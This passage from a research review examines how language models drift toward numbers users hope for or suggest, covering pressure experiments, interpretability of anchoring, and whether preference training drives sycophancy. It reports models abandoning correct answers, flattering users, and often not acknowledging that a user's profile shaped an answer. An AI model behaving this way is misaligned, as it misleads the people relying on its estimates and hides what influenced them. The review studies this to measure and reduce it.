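| A wrong answer and argument that another model had produced | 34% |

A relative loss of 34 percent would take accuracy from 59 percent to about 39 percent. Every model lost some accuracy, and reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss. With only 20 problems, the difference between 11 and 7 percent may be due to chance, but the effect of another model's argument is much larger.

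Part of that effect may come from how the researchers chose the arguments. They took each one from the most accurate model that got the problem wrong, so the mistakes were probably unusually convincing. The suggested answers could also differ from those in the other two conditions, so the argument may not explain the whole difference. The result still matters for anyone who pastes one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion. In the pricing experiment, Haiku gave little weight to a figure from "an LLM," but that figure came with no argument.

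Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, came closer to testing a figure the user hopes for. They gave eight models questions about companies' finances and applied three kinds of pressure: the user rejected the model's answer, rejected it and proposed a wrong one, or had a profile that favored a wrong answer from the start. In one example, the question was how fast the software company Palantir's revenue had grown. According to the profile, the user expected 15 to 17 percent a year, had reported AI assistants that calculated more than 18 percent, and could decide whether the company kept using the tool.

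The next table gives accuracy for three of the models. In FinanceBench, the model receives the relevant documents, while in Finance Agent it has to find them itself.

| Test and model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong answer | Profile favors a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench, GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| FinanceBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
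| FinanceBench, Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| Finance Agent, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 67% | 69% | 52% |
| Finance Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 63% | 44% | 66% |

All eight models scored between 80 and 85 percent on FinanceBench when the profile contained only harmless details, such as a preference for short answers, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop in scores.

GPT-5.2 resembles GPT Mini in the pricing experiment. Both mostly kept their answers after a challenge, but their answers shifted a lot when the slanted information came first. Opus 4.5 showed the reverse in Finance Agent, where it lost 21 points after a contradiction and none with the profile. In FinanceBench, however, the profile lowered its score more than the contradiction did.

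The profiles probably have a larger effect than a simple hope would. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write them to be as persuasive as possible, and many include claims of expertise or authority. Some also change the question. One profile says that the user's team uses a simplified formula to calculate the average time Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. The test marks a model wrong for using this formula, because the result differs from the reference answer, but the model may have given the user what they needed.

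The model should then include the formula it used in its answer, but the models often left out this kind of information. Depending on the model, 52 to 85 percent of the wrong answers that followed a slanted profile in FinanceBench included no acknowledgment that the user's preferences had affected the result.

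## Which answers move most, and what happens inside the model

A reply often gives no sign that a number in the request affected it, so it would help to know in advance which answers are likely to move. Owusu and Feldman studied six small open models and found that a model's certainty before it sees an anchor predicts how well its answer will resist the anchor, but its accuracy doesn't. Certainty here means how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer, right or wrong.

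### The certainty experiment

Owusu and Feldman took 50 factual questions at random from a collection of published anchoring studies. They asked each question in three versions: alone, after a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on a low number, and after the same sentence with a high number. For each version, they calculated the probability of each of nine fixed answers. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moved to different answers. They defined a model's certainty as the highest probability it gave to any of the nine answers without an anchor.

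Three of the models were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and three of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Each family had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a distilled model, meaning one trained on the output of a stronger model (here the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1). With two anchors per question, this gave 600 measurements.

When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the anchor moved 3.7 percentage points less of the probability, or 5.2 points less in a second analysis that allowed for differences between models and between questions. The error of the baseline estimate had no detectable effect in either analysis (p = 0.48 and 0.74). The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

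The link between greater certainty and a smaller shift was much stronger in models with further training. An increase of one standard deviation in certainty reduced the shift by 0.084 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.066 in the distilled ones, but by only 0.012 in the base models, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models' result is weak because the two models express certainty on different scales, and they note that the link appears when they analyze each model separately. But those separate analyses also let every question have its own typical shift, and each model has only one certainty value per question. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of certainty from the effect of the question, so the single-model certainty coefficients (−0.017 to −0.084) are hard to trust. The pooled results don't have this problem.

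### Why a certain answer moves less

Simple arithmetic could produce most of this pattern. Suppose an anchor triples the odds of the answer that matches it. If a model has no preference among the nine answers, it gives each a probability of 11 percent, and the anchor raises one of them to 27 percent, a shift of 16 points. If a model gives 92 percent to one answer and 1 percent to each of the others, an anchor that matches one of the others raises its probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent, a shift of 2 points. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the shift is just as small when the 92 percent answer is wrong.

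Models also seem more likely to abandon uncertain answers when given a counterargument. *Who Flips?* reports that models' original answers contained more hedging when they later abandoned them than when they kept them.

### A steady answer can be wrong

Suppose the kitchen renovation costs $80,000 because local prices have risen recently. One model was trained on the old prices and gives 90 percent of its probability to $64,000. Another gives 35 percent to $80,000 and spreads the rest over lower and higher figures. If the request also contains the order number 40,000, the first model's answer will probably stay at $64,000, while the second's may drop to $70,000. The second answer is still closer to the truth, but a tester who took resistance to the anchor as proof of knowledge would choose the first model. The first model would also pass the half-or-double test, so testers need to check accuracy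 separately.

Owusu and Feldman's results don't rule out that knowledge protects an answer, because they measured accuracy by the distance between a model's average answer and the truth, which can be small by luck when the list of answers is short. Their nine options for Gandhi's age at death average 73, and the correct answer is 78. A model that spread its probability evenly over the list would be off by 5 years and would count as more accurate than one that put all its probability on 72, which would be off by 6. Models are also usually more certain of facts they have learned well, so knowledge may protect an answer by making the model certain of it.

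Owusu and Feldman suggest using a model's certainty to flag answers that an anchor might easily move, which doesn't require knowing the true answer. A developer would have to set the certainty threshold for each model and type of prompt. *ClashEval* (2024), a test of what models do when a document contradicts them, found that the probabilities models gave their answers with and without the document weren't on comparable scales.

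### High anchors move answers more than low ones

The next table shows how much more probability moved after a high anchor than after a low one, and how often the average estimate moved toward the anchor. Chance alone would move it toward the anchor 50 percent of the time.

| Model | Extra shift after a high anchor | Moved toward low anchor | Moved toward high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.056 | 92% | 92% |
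| Qwen, base | 0.046 | 92% | 96% |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.035 (not significant) | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.128 | 50% | 86% |
| Llama, distilled | 0.023 (not significant) | 92% | 84% |
| Qwen, distilled | 0.025 | 74% | 90% |

On average, a high anchor moved about 5 percentage points more probability. The difference was largest when the model's certainty was in the middle of the range.

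Low anchors changed the instruction-tuned Qwen's answers, but not in a consistent direction. The slot machine sentence itself may have caused some of that change, since the baseline prompt didn't include it.

A later experiment by Owusu, Feldman and Sarah Wiegreffe, in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, uses a better baseline, which keeps the sentence but replaces the number with a string of X's. The researchers turned 100 questions from the same collection into multiple-choice questions and tested the base and instruction-tuned models again. In all four models, a high anchor still moved more probability than a low one. But the instruction-tuned Llama's average estimate fell by 6.3 percent of the range of answers after a low anchor and rose by only 2.3 percent after a high one. The model also moved toward low anchors on 92 percent of the questions, compared with 64 percent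 in the first study. Its weak response to low anchors in the first study may therefore have come from that study's format or baseline.

The choice of anchors could explain part of the asymmetry, though neither study tests this. For Gandhi's age, the high anchor of 79 is one year from the truth and the low anchor of 64 is fourteen years away. The same push raises the probability of an answer more if that answer was already plausible. If the high anchors in this collection are more often close to the models' unanchored answers, they will move more probability than the low anchors even if the models treat high and low numbers alike.

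Suggested prices don't produce the asymmetry in every model either. In the T-shirt experiment, a suggestion above the usual price moved GPT-5.4 Mini's answer much further than one equally far below it, but Claude Haiku 4.5's answer moved about as far in both directions.

### Copying from the prompt

Researchers have also tried to find out how an irrelevant number affects the answer. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and processes that list in a series of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token.

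Some anchoring may be plain copying by attention heads. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put short pieces of text in front of simple questions, such as what color mangoes are on the inside. Adding even a single random word, such as "Promotion," made the model more likely to give that word as its answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding them to the prompt could multiply that by 10 to 100. The researchers traced the effect to between 3 and 10 percent of the attention heads. Setting the output of those heads to zero removed most of the effect.

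*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) looked for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B using 19 kinds of question. A single set of 80 heads, chosen using a mixture of questions, reduced the copying about as well as sets chosen separately for each kind, so the model seems to have some general mechanism for copying.

If numbers work like words, a slot machine that stops on 64 makes "64" a more likely answer. The certainty experiment included 64 among its nine options. But copying the anchor would not by itself make nearby answers such as 67 more likely. Owusu and Feldman report only the overall shifts, so we can't tell how much of the change came from answers that repeated the anchor.

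### Which layers matter

Huang and colleagues used a technique called activation patching to find where an anchor affects the model's processing. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The technique needs three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to chosen tokens, including the anchor and the subject of the question.
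3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, for one token at one layer.

If restoring an activation brings the answer probabilities closer to those of the clean run, the answer depends on information in that activation. Repeating the third run for different tokens and layers shows where the important information is.

Huang and colleagues applied this to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using six higher-or-lower questions and four with unrelated numbers, all chosen because they had already found anchoring on them. In the higher-or-lower questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only in layers before the middle, and no more than the question's ordinary subject words did. The model's first reply, "Higher" or "Lower," had almost no effect. Unrelated numbers had a weaker effect than the subject words, and rarely in the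 later layers.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that anchoring is "shallow." Attention heads may have passed the anchor's information to later tokens by the middle layers, in which case restoring the activation at the anchor's own position would make little difference even though the anchor still affected the answer. The method also measures how much the answer depends on a token, not whether the token pulls the answer toward the anchor. The sample is small, with ten questions in one model.

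### Which connections carry the effect

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways* examines the connections between a model's parts. Its measure compares the score of the correct answer with the score of the answer that matches the anchor:

*m* = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor's answer

The model converts these scores into probabilities, so a fall in *m* raises the odds of the anchor's answer against the correct one. After a high anchor, *m* fell by an average of 0.31 in the base Llama, which multiplies those odds by about 1.4, and by 1.41 in the instruction-tuned one, which multiplies them by about 4.

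The researchers labeled the options with shuffled letters, and the model had to reply with a letter. Simply copying the token "79" from the slot machine sentence can't explain this result, because the model must also connect the number with the option that contains it before that number can make "F" a more likely reply.

Testing every connection separately would take far too many runs, so the researchers estimated each connection's importance by multiplying how much its signal changes when the anchor appears by how sensitive *m* is to that signal. To check the resulting ranking, they kept the highest-ranked connections at their values from the prompt without a number, gave everything else its values from the prompt with the anchor, and measured how much of the fall in *m* this prevented.

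Connections explained the effect better than whole components such as attention heads. In each model, about two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections for low anchors were also in the top 5 percent for high anchors. Protecting the top connections for one kind of anchor prevented, on average, 72 to 99 percent of the fall in *m* caused by the other kind.

Base and instruction-tuned models shared almost as many of their top connections, 64 to 66 percent, but these transferred less reliably. In the base Qwen, protecting its own top 5 percent of connections prevented 92 percent of the fall caused by low anchors, while protecting the top 5 percent from the instruction-tuned Qwen prevented only 29 percent. The transfer was usually much better for high anchors.

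These figures for small sets of connections are noisy. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the connections found using high anchors prevented 81 percent of the effect of low anchors, while those found using low anchors prevented 41 percent. Across all the set sizes tested, connections found in one version of a model did nearly as well in the other version as that version's own connections. Instruction tuning therefore appears to change which few connections matter most without creating an entirely different route.

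The results for the Llama models agree with those of Huang and colleagues: the most important connections start in the earlier layers. In the Qwen models, these connections start mostly in the middle and later layers, so an early effect may be a feature of Llama rather than of anchoring in general.

### Which part of the prompt matters

Valencia-Clavijo's method doesn't require looking inside the model. Each prompt had four parts: a sentence about a spinner or similar device, a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the number itself, which appeared in the first two parts. Including or leaving out each part gives 16 versions. The number's contribution to an answer is the average change in the logarithm of that answer's probability when the number is added to each of the eight versions without it. This average is called a Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power.

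Valencia-Clavijo averaged these contributions over every answer from 0 to 100 percent and compared high anchors with low ones. In the small model Gemma-2B, raising the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the estimated share of South American countries in the United Nations from 23 to 52 percent, and the anchor's average contribution also rose. But in GPT-Neo-125M, the same change raised the estimate for Asian countries from 47 to 56 percent while the anchor's average contribution fell.

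This mismatch is possible because an anchor can make high answers more likely and low answers less likely without changing the average over all of them. The average mostly shows whether the anchor makes the model more likely to reply with any percentage, so the change in the estimate is better evidence of anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo states that the method doesn't identify the internal mechanism.

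### Do these findings apply to larger models?

The anchoring experiments in this section used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the models was told that its anchor was evidence. Larger models may respond differently. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely a sentence becomes once it has appeared in the prompt. Across 26 models from seven families, the effect weakened as models grew. If anchoring depends partly on the same kind of copying, unrelated numbers should affect larger models less, as Huang and colleagues found.

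The link with certainty may still hold. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gpt-oss-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, ignored anchors on well-known facts but adopted them for invented quantities. We would expect this pattern if certainty makes answers less susceptible to anchors, although the study didn't measure certainty directly.

None of these experiments included a hoped-for figure, so they can't detect any internal process that responds to the user's wishes.

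## What preference training does to the pull of a user's number

In the open models that researchers have followed through training, most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Researchers still often blame preference training, because people who compare two answers tend to favor the one that agrees with the user. The reward model learns to predict those choices and so scores agreeing answers higher, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each of these steps does happen in some cases. If this explanation holds for numbers, a model should move further toward a hoped-for figure after preference training than before it.

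### How a small preference could grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) A common type of reward model gives each answer a score *r*, such that

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose a car seller hopes for $14,000, and raters choose an appraisal of $12,500 over one of $9,500 in 55 percent of comparisons. The two scores then differ by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2. Training raises the average score while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behavior. Ideally, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

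old probability × e^(β × r),

where β is the strength of the training. If the model used to answer $12,500 in 20 percent of cases and $9,500 in the rest, a β of 5 raises the 20 percent to about 40 percent, and a β of 10 raises it to 65 percent. A slight preference among raters has turned the higher price into the model's usual answer. The change is much smaller if the model was nearly certain to begin with. From a starting point of 1 percent, a β of 10 raises the higher price only to 7 percent.

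The outcome also depends on how strongly raters dislike the worst agreeing answers. Say the model has ten equally likely ways to agree with the seller. Raters choose each of nine over the honest appraisal 55 percent of the time, but they choose the tenth, which is absurd, only 5 percent of the time. The ten answers then score 0.11 lower on average than the honest appraisal. Very light training makes agreement slightly less common, but stronger training makes it more common by shifting the model toward the nine answers that raters liked.

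Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then drew several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

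The scores predict which way behavior will change. But the correction scored higher on most questions, so this result alone doesn't imply that preference training makes a model more sycophantic overall. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep agreement from increasing, though they didn't train a model with it. In the example with two appraisals, the penalty is 0.2, the difference between the scores.

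### What raters and reward models favor

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then tried to predict which answer in each pair human raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no feature changed the chance that raters would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers.

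Users are often right, and a good answer should then match their beliefs. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid. In the three collections of human comparisons they examined, the chosen and rejected answers were most often equally agreeable. The chosen answer was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected answer was, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

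The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, results varied widely between collections. Raters favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and by 3.4 points in a collection from paid crowdworkers. In the third collection, whose developers sought out raters with diverse values, raters slightly favored disagreement. Much seems to depend on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge. The study did not involve training a model on these data, and a model might still learn to agree in general from cases where agreeing was right.

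Raters may do worse with prices, because few of them can tell which of two appraisals is correct. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that corrected it and one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher in 45 percent of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing reply higher 95 percent of the time across all the misconceptions.

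Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the rater also wrote the request, because the rater may share the mistaken belief. This conjecture would clearly apply to a seller who rates an appraisal of their own car.

Reward models can also favor a user's wrong answer over the correct one they would otherwise score highest. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, each on questions where it had given the correct answer the top score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24 and 63 percent of the time. The highest rate came from an older model, but one of the four newer ones reached 58 percent. The older model favored correct suggestions only 60 percent of the time, so it barely distinguished them from wrong ones. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting one pattern from the models'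 internal activity, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

A related bias against expressions of uncertainty may matter just as much for estimates. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". They also selected the correct answer less often when it included such a phrase. An honest appraisal usually needs a range or a caveat, and training a model to maximize these scores would discourage both.

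### Agreement before and after preference training

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and partly blamed the weight it had given to short-term user feedback. That fits the usual explanation, but one incident doesn't show what preference training normally does.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed results in 2023. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback toward what users wanted to hear and repeated their mistakes more often. But when they sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning started, so earlier training stages probably contributed to it.

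The most systematic comparison is *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The first of three tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinion when offered two options, where 50 percent would be neutral. The third measures flattery in personal advice, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. All scores are percentages.

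| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
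| Flattery in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average change was only 0.3 points. Three of the four increases occurred in OLMo 3, so the details of a developer's training probably matter more than whether it includes a preference stage. OLMo 3's largest jump on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct.

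Yang and colleagues also looked in the training data for the source of the sycophancy. In each model, they identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly samples of the training data produced it. In two of the three models, examples from the instruction and preference stages scored about the same on average. But each model was trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every model were instruction data. The measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the high-scoring examples contained many words like "pleased" and "glad."

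The evidence doesn't fully rule out preference training as a cause. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers scored higher on this pattern than the rejected ones. Much of the instruction data also came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, so a pattern that small models learn from instruction examples may have originated in the preferences of another model's raters.

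The judge in preference training can also be a language model that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor agreement. A language model then wrote grading criteria for each value and its opposite. The criteria for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps of training, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests if its training criteria emphasized the values and 36.9 percent if they emphasized the opposites. The difference is modest given that the researchers chose the values to produce one, and randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement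 by 7 points on average across 14 models.

### Influence and firmness

Counting changed answers can give the wrong idea of what training does. A model changes its answer only when the suggestion's influence is greater than the firmness with which it held the original. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the two separately in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to final releases. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B," and read the probability of each letter from the model:

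firmness = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer), without the suggestion

influence = firmness − the same difference with the suggestion

Suppose a base model gives 60 percent to C and 20 percent to B. Its firmness is ln(60/20), or 1.1, so a suggestion of B with an influence of 2 changes the answer. After further training, the model gives 95 percent to C and 1 percent to B, so its firmness is 4.6. The answer then stays the same even if the suggestion's influence doubles to 4. A tester who counted changed answers would conclude that training had made the model more resistant, even though the suggestion's influence had doubled.

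In the experiment, training after the base stage made models 2 to 20 times as firm. Accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The final models changed their answers less often than the base models mainly because they were firmer, not because suggestions influenced them less.

The base models already gave more weight to some sources than to others. For example, a professor's opinion usually had more influence than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time." Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its final versions on every question set, and the same source had more influence before and after training in 196 of 200 cases. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the influence of the professor's statement. Part of what looks like deference may be closer to anchoring, because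 mentioning an answer makes a model more likely to give it, whether or not anyone endorses it.

Later training did make models more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released versions abandoned over half of their loosely held ones. Models gave in more often when the user named another answer. The later versions adopted that answer on 61 to 100 percent of questions when it came as a reply, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. This happened even without preference training. The instruction-tuned version of Tülu 3 gave in more often than the preference-trained one, although in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage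 of training.

These results seem to conflict with the table above, in which base models abandon correct answers most often. Differences between the tests may explain this. Yang and colleagues had models write out their answers and then gave them increasingly forceful rebuttals, including arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and recorded only a single-letter answer.

The distinction between a claim in the prompt and an objection in conversation also helps with an older dispute over whether base models agree with users' opinions. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' opinions, and that preference training neither increased nor removed the tendency. Yao and colleagues recount that a later test of OpenAI's base models found little or no agreement. The base models in the table sided with about 72 percent of users'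 opinions on questions from the 2022 study, which supports the original finding.

### The same distinction for numbers

How far an estimate moves toward a suggested figure also depends on how accurate the model's own estimate is, not only on how much the model trusts the user. Suppose a homeowner suggests $78,000 for the kitchen that the model prices at $64,000, and such suggestions have a typical error of $10,000. As with the contractor's quote earlier, a model with a baseline error of $5,000 should move 20 percent of the way, to $66,800. A model with a baseline error of $10,000 should move 50 percent of the way, to $71,000. The second model is no more sycophantic than the first, because it moves further only to account for its larger baseline error and trusts the homeowner the same amount.

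This can hide a change for the worse. Imagine that training halves a model's baseline error from $10,000 to $5,000, and that its pull share falls from 0.6 to 0.4. That looks like progress, but the share that the evidence justifies has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so the unjustified part has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. Rearranging the weighting formula shows how accurate the model implicitly takes the suggestion to be:

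implied error of the suggestion = baseline error × √((1 − pull share) / pull share)

The result is about $8,200 before training and $6,100 after it. The model already trusted the homeowner too much, and training made this worse.

Training could also make a model firmer without making it more accurate, which is roughly what Yao and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. A model's pull share might then fall to 0.2 while its baseline error stays at $10,000, and the model would give a useful contractor's quote less than half the weight it should. A firmer model will also pass the half-or-double test more easily, even if its tendency to follow a wish is unchanged. To compare two stages of training fairly, testers should group questions by how much the baseline answers vary and compare the stages within each group.

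### Whether instruction tuning creates anchoring

Owusu and Feldman found that base models already anchor, but instruction tuning might still strengthen the effect. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three other biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, though they did not study anchoring. One of the three was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

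In a later experiment, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data. They trained each combination three times with different random settings and scored every resulting model on 32 biases, including anchoring. Scores should be similar among models that share instruction data if that data creates the biases, or among models that share a base if the biases come from the earlier training.

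Sharing a base model mattered more than sharing instruction data. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. Even the grouping by base is weak, but the researchers found that it also scored higher in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

This supports the view that instruction tuning mostly reveals or adjusts tendencies that a base model already has, but the adjustments can be large. On one measure of belief bias, the original instruction tuning moved T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. The grouping depends on all 32 scores together, so it can't show where anchoring in particular comes from. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of preference training.

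### A reason to lean toward what users expect

Sycophancy could also benefit a company even when nobody rewards agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyze a company that advertises its model as very accurate and wants users to keep believing that it is. The model is less accurate than advertised on the user's topic. The user doesn't know this and judges each answer by how likely it is to have come from a model as accurate as advertised.

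In the kitchen example, the homeowner expects a price of $78,000, with a typical error of $10,000, and the model's own evidence points to $64,000. If the model's typical error were $5,000, as advertised, it would answer $66,800. Its actual error is $10,000, so it should answer $71,000. An answer close to the user's expectation is therefore a sign of a weaker model. If the homeowner never checks answers, the company does best with a model that exaggerates the disagreement and answers about $69,100. Checking every answer with the same probability reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

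The conclusion can reverse if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. An answer near $78,000 is then less likely to be checked, and a check would tend to expose the weaker model. The company now does best by moving some answers closer to the user's expectation than the evidence justifies. The theory predicts that this shift disappears on topics where the model is almost as accurate as advertised or knows almost nothing.

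Cheng and Reshidi offer a proof rather than data, and they treat the user's expectation as real evidence. A hope isn't evidence, but the behavior they assume is plausible for hopes too. A seller who hoped for $14,000 is probably more likely to look up other prices after hearing $9,500 than after hearing $12,500. Raters might behave the same way. If they check only the appraisals that surprise them, they will find more mistakes in those, and their ratings will favor expected answers even if they don't care about agreement.

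### From claims to numbers

None of the studies cited here measures how the effect of a user's hoped-for number changes across the stages of training. The idea that preference training strengthens its pull is an inference from research on claims, opinions and multiple-choice answers. The closest test is a sentence Yao and colleagues used, "For reasons of my own, I'm really hoping the answer is B." It expresses a wish with no evidence behind it, but a model can only choose B or not, whereas it can move a price estimate part of the way toward the user's number.

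The inference could be wrong in either direction. Raters and reward models may penalize a wrong answer to a factual question because the right one is well known, but they have no such check when two appraisals of a used car both look reasonable. Preference training may also make a model's prices firmer, so that a user's number moves them less.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have released a copy of the model from each training stage. A researcher could run the half-or-double test on every copy, using questions with similar variation in the baseline answers. Testing a reward model would require only pairs of appraisals that differ in price. If the score of the $12,500 appraisal rises relative to the $9,500 one when the seller mentions hoping for $14,000, the model is rewarding closeness to the seller's figure, and training with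 it would probably increase the pull.

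## Making the estimate independent of the number

If the model never receives the number, the number can't affect its estimate. Removing the number takes some work, so most people first try something easier, such as telling the model to ignore it.

### Instructions and warnings

An instruction costs one sentence, but the number stays in the prompt, so the probability of each possible price can still depend on it.

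Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether telling GPT-4 and GPT-4o to ignore a number would reduce its influence, using twelve questions from an online prediction game. Each prompt included a fact, such as last Sunday's temperature in a question about next Sunday's, and another player's high or low prediction. When the prompt also told the model to ignore the prediction, the average anchoring index, calculated from means, rose from 0.88 to 0.89 in GPT-4 and from 0.78 to 0.88 in GPT-4o. Some movement toward a prediction can be reasonable when the prompt doesn't forbid it, but a model that followed the instruction would have had an index of zero. The instruction also called the prediction an expert's answer, which may have made it more persuasive.

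Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026), an article in a public relations trade publication, describes a test by Zaynab Shahid on three open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered ten anchoring questions with and without a general warning that named anchoring, defined it and told them to resist it. Estimates were 1.9 times as large after a high anchor as after a low one without the warning, and 1.6 times as large with it. On a logarithmic scale the warning removed about a quarter of the effect, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

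Naming a bias may also backfire. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, naming the effect slightly raised the anchoring index for invented quantities. The study also tested framing, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are worded as gains or as losses. When the prompt didn't name the effect, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the safe option under both wordings. When it did, the model chose that option 99 percent of the time under the gain wording and 38 percent under the loss wording. The model may have been reproducing what it had learned about framing experiments. Those prompts named the effect without warning against it, so they don't directly test warnings, but anyone who writes a warning should check that it doesn't increase the bias.

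*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) concludes that a model's report of whether a number influenced its estimate depends on how the question is worded, not on the actual influence. The study tested two Claude models on 30 numerical estimation problems. When asked whether anything "could bias your estimate," the models reported a possible influence 100 percent of the time before answering and 98 percent afterward. Nearly any number *could* bias an estimate, so a yes doesn't help to identify the estimates that moved.

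### More reasoning

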